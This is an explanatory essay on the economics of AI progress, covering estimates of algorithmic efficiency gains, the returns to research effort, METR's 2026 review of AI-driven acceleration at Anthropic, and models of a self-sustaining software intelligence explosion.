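Chip research kept paying off, although this evidence is sometimes taken to mean that research stops doing so. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about twenty times over roughly the same four decades, so the returns to research were about 5. Research productivity falls in any field where effort grows and the pace of progress stays constant, so the fall is weak evidence of a coming wall. In AI, the fall is unusually fast. If effort triples every year and the pace doesn't change, each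 unit of effort contributes two thirds less growth than the year before, compared with a decline of about 7% a year in chips.

Better algorithms have driven progress in other parts of computing too, though unevenly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies of this. In one, 2019 programs for solving logic puzzles, running on 1999 computers, solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers, so twenty years of better methods helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. Another study followed more than 100 families of algorithms and found that many had stagnated while others had improved enormously. AI methods have improved unusually fast by these standards.

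### How fast AI methods improve

To measure the pace for language models, Ho and colleagues gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose size, training data and test results they could establish. They started from a known formula for how well a model predicts text:

loss = c + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. More parameters and more text both lower the loss, but not below c. Ho and colleagues let N and D count for more each year, as if newer models had more parameters and training text than they really did. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is the yearly increase that best fits the data. They tried about 90 versions of this statistical model and chose among them by how well each predicted results left out of the fit.

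On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, so methods become 2.7 times as efficient each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means methods become between 6.3 and 1.8 times as efficient each year. Over the whole period, growth in compute improved the models more than better methods did.

The calculation assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models and changing one component at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement over an older design called the LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

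Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. Another large gain, which also grew with scale, came from a rule published in 2022 that developers should enlarge models and their training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and this rule account for 88% of the gains they could explain up to 2023, measured in logarithms.

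If they are right, part of what looks like steady invention comes from growing compute. Suppose that nobody had improved the transformer after 2017 but training runs had kept growing. A researcher measuring against the LSTM would still have recorded progress every year, because the transformer's advantage over it grows with scale, while one measuring against the 2017 transformer would have recorded none. The weak point is that the experiments were small, so results for the largest runs rest on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, while the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model family from Meta, has 405 billion.

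In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated progress in methods from what models can do. They compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. Within a family, models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. Across the industry, horizons had grown faster than this relationship would predict from the growth in compute, and Whitfill and colleagues attributed the rest to better methods. This implies that methods improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. The estimate includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, which Ho and colleagues left out.

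The highest figures also cover this later work. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about sixfold a year, based on results across many benchmarks, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one of tenfold a year for the entire process of building a model. The last column of the next table shows each logarithmic growth rate divided by 1.09, the average growth rate of research effort since 2022.

| Estimate | What researchers hold fixed | Progress per year | Logarithmic rate | Returns to research |
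|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | Pretraining loss | 1.5× | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | Pretraining loss | 2.5× | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss | 2.7× | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 1.27 | 1.2 |
| Estimate cited by Genewein and colleagues | Benchmark results | 6× | 1.79 | 1.6 |
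| Estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Performance of the finished model | 10× | 2.30 | 2.1 |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's reasoning without changing its pretraining loss, so the first three rows would not include that gain. The last two may overstate what continuing research can deliver, since a new kind of training can bring a large gain once and smaller ones afterwards. Some of the gain comes from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues note that filtering pretraining text seems to give a one-time boost, while AI systems might help produce more data for the later phases of training.

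A statistical correction that greatly reduces an estimate of total progress can have a much smaller effect on the annual rate. Gundlach and colleagues mention an argument by Parker Whitfill that older studies credited methods with some of the gains from compute, because both rose together. Correcting for this might cut the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 from 22,000-fold to perhaps 2,200-fold. The annual improvement over those eleven years would fall only from about 2.5-fold to 2-fold.

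Progress of threefold a year, a common round figure, gives returns of 1.0. But most of the evidence on pretraining progress covers 2012 to 2023, while the figure for growth in effort covers the boom that followed. If effort grew more slowly before 2022, the returns in those years were higher than those in the table.

Tadepalli counts only staff as effort and relies mainly on the falling cost of running models. He estimates a value of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He also lists earlier estimates from other researchers, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. A value of 1 is a reasonable starting point, but nobody can yet rule out 0.5 or 2.

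### When effort slows or stops

Suppose that effort has grown at 1.09 a year, the returns are 1, and then effort stays at its current level. The push term disappears and only the drag remains:

d(ln g_A)/dt = −β g_A

If g_0 is the growth rate on the day effort stops growing, the solution is

g_A(t) = g_0 / (1 + β g_0 t)

The rate has halved when β g_0 t = 1. Before the freeze, push and drag were equal, so β g_0 = λ × 1.09. With λ = 1, the rate halves in 1/1.09 = 0.92 years, or 11 months. The table shows this case over five years.

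| Years after effort stops growing | Growth rate of efficiency | Efficiency | Efficiency if effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 4.3 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 6.5 | 233 |

Progress slows sharply but never stops. Efficiency used to double every 7.6 months, but after the freeze the first doubling takes 11 months, the second 22 and the third 44. Someone comparing models from one year to the next could easily mistake this for a stall, even though researchers would still be adding the same amount of efficiency every year.

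The 11-month halving time doesn't depend on the returns to research, but it does depend on λ. If methods had been improving tenfold a year, their growth rate would also halve in 11 months, but efficiency would still rise about 51-fold in five years because the growth rate started much higher. With λ = 0.5, the halving takes 22 months, because growing effort had been contributing less to progress in a field with so much duplicated work.

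A gradual slowdown is more likely than a freeze. The next table applies the model to the earlier projection of effort to 2030, with λ and the returns both equal to 1 and efficiency initially tripling each year.

| Year | Growth in effort | Growth in efficiency | Efficiency relative to 2026 | If effort tripled every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.2× | 2.7× | 2.7 | 3 |
| 2028 | 1.9× | 2.3× | 6.1 | 9 |
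| 2029 | 1.6× | 2.0× | 12 | 27 |
| 2030 | 1.4× | 1.7× | 21 | 81 |

Efficiency responds to changes in effort with a delay, so it grows faster than effort throughout. By 2030 it is about a quarter of what steady tripling would have produced. These figures include only human researchers and experimental compute, so substantial research by AI systems would raise them.

### Duplicated work and waiting time

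A forecaster can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, because doubling both would leave the balanced pace unchanged. Tadepalli points out that historical data can therefore identify the returns to research but not the duplication penalty by itself. A forecaster needs λ separately to predict what happens soon after effort jumps or stalls. A tenfold jump in effort at first makes progress ten times as fast if λ = 1, but only about three times as fast if λ = 0.5.

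Competing laboratories are a source of duplication. If three companies keep their methods secret, each may run the same experiments and make the same discovery. Their combined staff and chips then grow much faster than the number of different ideas tried.

Adding staff can speed up other research only so much, because some steps have to follow one another. A year-long project might consist of nine months of work that people can divide among themselves and a three-month training run whose result they need before they can continue. With ten times the staff, the nine months might shrink to about four weeks, and the project would take 3.9 months. Even with unlimited staff it would take three months, so it could never go more than four times as fast.

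The Jones equation has no such waiting time and treats effort as turning into progress at once. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their own model makes the same simplification, and that in reality training alone must cause some delay between getting compute and releasing a better system. A delay only shifts the whole path by a few months while effort grows steadily, but it matters more after a sudden change. A laboratory that doubles its experiments today may not have a better system until its next large training run ends, and models can keep improving for a while after a cut in research.

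### Whether researchers can replace compute

Adding researchers and compute into one quantity also obscures how well one can substitute for the other. If chips ran short, a laboratory might be able to compensate by hiring people to plan experiments more carefully, or ideas might pile up because nobody could test them.

Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to researchers rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. At zero, laboratories need the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Above 1, laboratories can replace one with the other fairly easily.

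Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from differences in the relative prices of compute and labour. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute, but −0.10 (standard error 0.18), effectively zero, when they counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of the largest models. The first estimate suggests that researchers can replace compute, and the second suggests that they can't replace it at all.

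The disagreement is about whether experiments must grow along with the models. If small training runs reliably show how a method will work in large ones, a fixed stock of chips can test many ideas. If only large runs are informative, useful experiments need more compute with each new generation of models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important methods did better at larger scales, which supports the second view, though they detected this in experiments with very small models.

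To see how much depends on the answer, suppose again that researchers have a third of the weight in research effort and compute two thirds. A standard formula that allows for substitution is

R = (1/3 × L^ρ + 2/3 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is the number of researchers, E is experimental compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The table shows what happens if a laboratory hires more researchers but gets no more compute.

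| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with ten times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2× | No limit |
| 1 | 2.2× | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

The fixed weights used so far correspond to the second row. As long as staff and compute grow at similar rates, the choice of row makes little difference, so past data provide little evidence about which row is right. The choice would matter a lot if compute stopped growing while the supply of research labour kept growing.

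Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and comparing the results. They admit that this would be expensive, and suggest that a company could instead ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### A forecast driven by compute alone

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast that compute alone limits research. Their version of the Jones equation replaces research effort with experimental compute, so neither human nor AI researchers can speed up progress without more chips.

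They combined this with the link they had found between effective compute and time horizons. If g_H is the growth rate of the horizon and g_C that of training compute, then

g_H = 0.454 × (g_C + g_A)

The figure 0.454 means that 1% more effective compute goes with a time horizon about 0.45% longer. In the long run, g_A is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute, which is assumed to grow at the same rate as training compute. The whole right-hand side of the equation is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if that rate halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

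The forecast uses estimates of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, based on tax filings and figures from Epoch AI, and then follows OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. On that path, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, four years later than if compute had kept its earlier trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

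Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. Suppose horizons double every seven months at first and every 14 months once compute growth has halved. Going from an 8-hour working day to a 40-hour week takes 2.3 doublings, so the slowdown adds 16 months. Going from a day to a 167-hour month takes 4.4 doublings, so the slowdown adds about two and a half years.

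The result holds up fairly well when human researchers are added to the model. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, with human researchers included, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns to compute would make the delays longer. Their data on the two model families showed some sign of diminishing returns. With a curve that allows for them, week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

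Two of the model's inputs have become less reliable. OpenAI's revenue has since grown so fast that its spending may not follow a plan from 2025. The model also assumes that time horizons have grown at a constant rate. In METR's updated figures, which Tadepalli cites, horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days from 2023 on, a growth rate about 1.5 times as high. Unless the growth rate of research compute rose by as much, something besides compute was speeding up progress, most likely reinforcement learning for reasoning.

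The central assumption still deserves weight because there is evidence that better methods need scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new methods help only if training compute grows along with them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving, however many new methods researchers found.

They also give a reason to doubt that case. Laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute and looked for methods that would use it. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as many university researchers already do. This change would shorten the delays that Whitfill and colleagues project, but no one has measured how much progress it could bring.

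## Adding the research done by AI systems

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, so research effort can grow faster than staff and chips. Better models do more research, which makes algorithms more efficient and so improves the next models. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to this feedback loop, but the loop still seems too weak to sustain itself. How far it falls short is very uncertain, because nobody has a good measure of how much research effort AI systems add.

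### How strong the loop must be

Suppose a new method makes training 10% more efficient. The next model is then better than it would have been, and researchers who use it get more done. If their extra work raises efficiency by another 5%, that gain leads to another 2.5%, and so on, the total gain approaches 20%. The loop doubles the original gain but then fades out. For it to keep going, each round would have to produce at least as large a gain as the round before.

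Cunningham and colleagues turn this idea into a test that multiplies three elasticities:

returns to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

The returns to research link growth in efficiency to growth in effort, as before. The response of research effort is how much more research effort a company gets from better AI systems, with the same staff and chips. The response of capabilities is how much better models become when methods improve.

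The test follows from the Jones equation, in which the yearly addition to efficiency is δR^λ A^(1−β). Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency leads, through better AI systems, to f% more research effort. The yearly addition then rises by (1 − β) + λf percent. Progress speeds up by itself if this is more than 1%, which is the same as

(λ/β) × f > 1

Here λ/β is the returns to research, and f is the other two elasticities multiplied together.

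To quantify the test, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities in ECI points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute, which goes with a score about 4.5 points higher across models. With returns to research of 1, they find that the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort, and that doubles efficiency again.

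They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point, a little under 60% of the required strength. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point.

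### Why the estimate could be far off

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people judging their own productivity. The figure also describes human work, which is only part of research. If we give researchers a third of the weight in research effort, as in the earlier calculations, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by only 1.6. That is about 3% per ECI point, a fifth of what the loop requires.

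Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains, between 1.4 and 2 times. With the same weight, a twofold gain gives about 1.4% per point, roughly a tenth of the required strength. Naam has argued that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, and these two calculations cover the same range. He and a forecaster who uses 9% therefore disagree mainly about whether faster researchers produce proportionally more research.

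An average since early 2025 may also hide a recent rise. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said in October 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic's models were gaining about 28 ECI points a year, or 1.9 times the recent industry trend, they would have gained about 7 points in three months. A doubling of the reported gain over 7 points is a rise of about 10% per point, even if we take the employees' answers at face value and count them as a rise in all research effort.

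We shouldn't take these figures at face value. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they came from informal polls on the company's Slack and that METR regarded them as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers. Also, a programmer who finishes a task 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment.

Spending offers another way to estimate how much research effort AI systems add. Cunningham and colleagues treat a better model as equivalent to running more copies of a worse one. Older data suggest that one extra ECI point is equivalent to running roughly 15% to 35% more copies. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of a company's research spending that goes on running AI researchers. That share would have to be between half and all to reach the 15% threshold.

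No company publishes that share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. The estimate of what an extra point is worth is also uncertain, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and model generations. But it suggests the loop will stay below the threshold until companies spend about as much on AI researchers as on everything else in research.

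### METR's review of Anthropic

METR looked for a speed-up more directly, in the models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

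METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's in-house version of ECI, and the 95% interval around that figure covers only statistical error. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

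According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae notes that the period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. With much less confidence, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

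If compute growth stays the same, doubling the pace of ECI requires methods to improve more than twice as fast, because growing compute had been producing more than half the gains. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, and its methods used to become three times as efficient each year. A 1.9-fold speed-up in ECI would then require methods to become about 34 times as efficient each year, and a 1.4-fold speed-up would require about nine times. Either would be a remarkable change in one year, and 34-fold is far above any published estimate of algorithmic progress. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from training that helps on benchmark-like tasks without making methods much more efficient in general.

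Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR says the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that the company withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

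### What the companies say about their own pace

Anthropic's estimate had been moving toward METR's figure for months. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

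In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the loop.) Later documentation for the model Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

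The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning sign. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. When the estimate is uncertain and close to 2, it is hard to tell whether the pace has doubled.

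OpenAI has attributed its gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute. This can be consistent with METR's findings, because METR studied only Anthropic and the two companies may use AI differently. AI systems may also have helped with OpenAI's long-term research, which makes the causes hard to separate. Still, forecasters shouldn't assume that every leading laboratory has sped up as much as Anthropic seems to have.

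The findings surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In August 2025, experts in a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite gave a median chance of only 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. These forecasts now look somewhat low, although one company's benchmark scores aren't enough to prove them wrong.

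### Why a doubled pace isn't self-sustaining

A loop half as strong as the test requires can still double the pace of progress. As in the example of the 10% improvement, each gain leads to another half as large, and these further gains add up to as much as the original. In general, a loop of strength s multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s), so progress is 1.25 times as fast at a strength of 0.2, twice as fast at 0.5, and ten times as fast at 0.9. Progress still needs growing inputs from outside until the strength reaches 1.

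Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5 and raises efficiency growth from threefold to ninefold a year. If the number of human researchers and the amount of compute then stop growing, the growth rate of efficiency halves in about 11 months, just as it would without the loop. After five years, efficiency is about 42 times its starting level, compared with 6.5 times without the loop, but its growth keeps slowing.

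The same thing happens more gently if inputs only slow down. The next table adds the loop to the earlier projection of efficiency, in which staff and compute grow more slowly each year up to 2030. It assumes that the loop has already had its full effect on the pace in 2026 and that the loop's strength stays constant. It leaves out the help that AI researchers get from larger training runs.

| Year | Efficiency relative to 2026, no loop | Loop strength 0.2 | Loop strength 0.5 | Growth over the year at strength 0.5 |
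|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 7.2× |
| 2028 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 37 | 5.2× |
| 2029 | 12 | 22 | 142 | 3.8× |
| 2030 | 21 | 44 | 427 | 3.0× |

If the loop has a strength of 0.5, methods improve 20 times as much by 2030 as they do without it. But the pace falls every year, and by 2030 efficiency is only tripling annually, as it did before AI systems helped much. A strong loop can make progress very fast for the next few years and still leave the field dependent on hiring and chips.

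Forecasters can't infer the loop's strength from METR's result alone, because a one-time jump in effort, such as giving every researcher a much better coding assistant, also speeds up progress for a while. To distinguish such a jump from the loop, they need to know whether each additional ECI point adds more research than the last. Cunningham and colleagues expect that it does for now. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the loop can become stronger even if the returns to research stay the same.

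### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Many forecasters expect the loop to pass the threshold once AI systems can do most of the research. They call the result a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration from better methods alone. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set off such an explosion.

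Good's conclusion needs another premise, because ideas also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson, whose 2025 analysis Tadepalli builds on, ask whether progress would speed up once AI systems can do all AI research. Suppose that whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if returns to research are above 1, meaning that doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, and more time if returns are below 1.

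The next table shows how much depends on this number. It assumes that the first doubling takes 7.6 months, as it does when efficiency triples every year, and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

| Returns to research | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | About 650 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | 16 years |
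| 1 | Takes the same time | 6.3 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | 4.0 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 2.1 years |

All these values are consistent with current evidence, so full automation could lead to a thousandfold gain in two years or to a steep slowdown.

Tadepalli's model allows for partial automation. It divides AI research into many tasks, and AI can improve in capability, the share of tasks it can do, or in efficiency at the tasks it already does. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. In this model, an explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

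He estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, with a wide 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, using METR's time horizons and data on how long research tasks take people. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold. He then ran the model many times with values drawn from the range of each input, and 49% of the runs produced an explosion. That share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

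These results are compatible with the calculation that puts the loop below the threshold. That calculation describes a time when people still direct most of the work, while Tadepalli's describes what happens as AI takes over more tasks. The loop could be far below the threshold in 2026 and pass it a few years later. But his model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so its 49% is not the probability of an explosion in the real world.

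### Experiments

In an afternoon, an AI system can propose a hundred ways to improve training, but finding out which ones work takes compute. The earlier evidence on how easily research labour can replace compute ranges from "fairly easily" to "not at all", and this uncertainty applies to AI researchers as much as to human ones. In the pessimistic case, the middle elasticity in the test falls toward zero.

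AI researchers and experiments also use the same chips, so a laboratory with a fixed stock can run more AI researchers only by running fewer experiments, unless better methods reduce the compute that both require. If new methods work well only in large models, the last elasticity in the test falls too.

METR saw no significant obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. This is only weak evidence against an immediate shortage of experiments at Anthropic, because METR changed its view of these obstacles several times during the review and has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, according to thezvi.

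Better AI can also raise revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model. The two loops together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The economic loop is slower because companies have to build factories, power supplies and data centres. Local opposition adds to the delay, and led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

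### Research judgement

Choosing which problem to work on, or noticing that a result looks wrong, may be harder to automate than writing code. If AI systems can't do these tasks, human researchers will limit how fast the rest of the work can go. In Tadepalli's model, with his preferred value for how well one task can make up for another, if AI systems have unlimited computing power and can do half of all research tasks while people concentrate on the other half, total research rises to at most about six times its original level. If AI systems can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times the original level.

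Research can still speed up a lot while a bottleneck remains, but the bottleneck limits how much efficiency alone can achieve. That limit rises quickly as AI takes over the last tasks, so those tasks matter more to a forecast than the many that AI already does well.

Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at research judgement. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Another study found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. But highly rated ideas may not produce good results, and a later study of attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in choosing what to do and in carrying it out.

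METR's interviews suggested that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a summary of the findings quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That is compatible with a doubled pace, because researchers can test more of their own ideas if AI takes over the routine work, though the number of good ideas still depends on the researchers.

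### Gains that are easy to check

AI research includes many problems with a clear score, such as making a program run faster or a training run cheaper. AI systems are good at these because they can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on such a problem, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but often fail at complex debugging.

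Progress on such problems can run out quickly. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that step's compute by 90% reduces the total by 45%. Eliminating the step's compute entirely reduces the total by 50%, and after that AI research can't help until AI can improve the other step. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, periods in which the loop is strong enough to sustain itself until the easy gains are gone.

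METR's evidence can't rule out such a spurt. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself warned the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks. AI research systems would be expected to improve themselves first on those same tasks.

The loop could sustain itself while most of the economy sees little change, because it needs only the skills used to optimise AI methods, and these could improve much faster than the skills a manager or a nurse needs. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in software, mathematics and similar fields, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still spread, because a system that is good only at optimisation might discover a method that lets models learn new jobs from very few examples. Progress in other fields could then speed up quickly.

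## Why steady progress can produce sudden abilities

An AI system can fail at a job for years and then become good at it within months, even if research never speeds up. This happens when a gradual improvement crosses a threshold. Forecasters can often predict the gradual improvement, such as a fall in pretraining loss, but they have rarely predicted which ability would appear at which point.

### Chains of steps

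Many jobs succeed only if every step in them does. If each step works with probability p and the steps are independent, a job with n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The last column of the table gives the number of steps in a job that a system completes half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
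|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99.9% takes a 100-step job from near-certain failure to a 90% chance of success. The job length in the last column changes much more evenly, growing about tenfold with each tenfold cut in the error rate. METR's time horizon also measures job length, so it can follow a smooth trend while one job after another goes from impossible to routine.

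Even so, success on a single job takes some time to rise. If the error rate starts at 4% per step and halves every year, success on a 100-step job rises from 1.7% to 13%, 37% and then 61% over three years. METR's time horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 on. If error rates halved that quickly, the same rise would take 13 months.

AI agents take longer to become capable of jobs that need high reliability. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord showed that METR's data roughly fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. In that model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon, which completes 12-hour tasks half the time, would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.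 With horizons doubling every 131 days, agents would reach 99% reliability on a given task about two years after reaching 50%.

These formulas leave out the ability to recover from mistakes. A system that gets 95% of steps right, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, ends up with 99.5% of steps right. It completes a 100-step job 61% of the time instead of 0.6%. Learning to check its work could therefore produce a large jump in how often a system finishes long jobs, even if it gets no better at the individual steps.

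Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a plan and all the numbers they needed, and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. The models made more errors when the conversation already contained errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. This may partly explain why reasoning models improved so quickly on long tasks.

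### All-or-nothing scoring and "emergent abilities"

A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can create the same effect as a chain of steps. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. If its accuracy on each digit rises to 90%, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. AI researchers had a well-known dispute over whether such jumps were real.

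In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They compared results from several model families at different amounts of training compute. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Other tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, followed a similar pattern.

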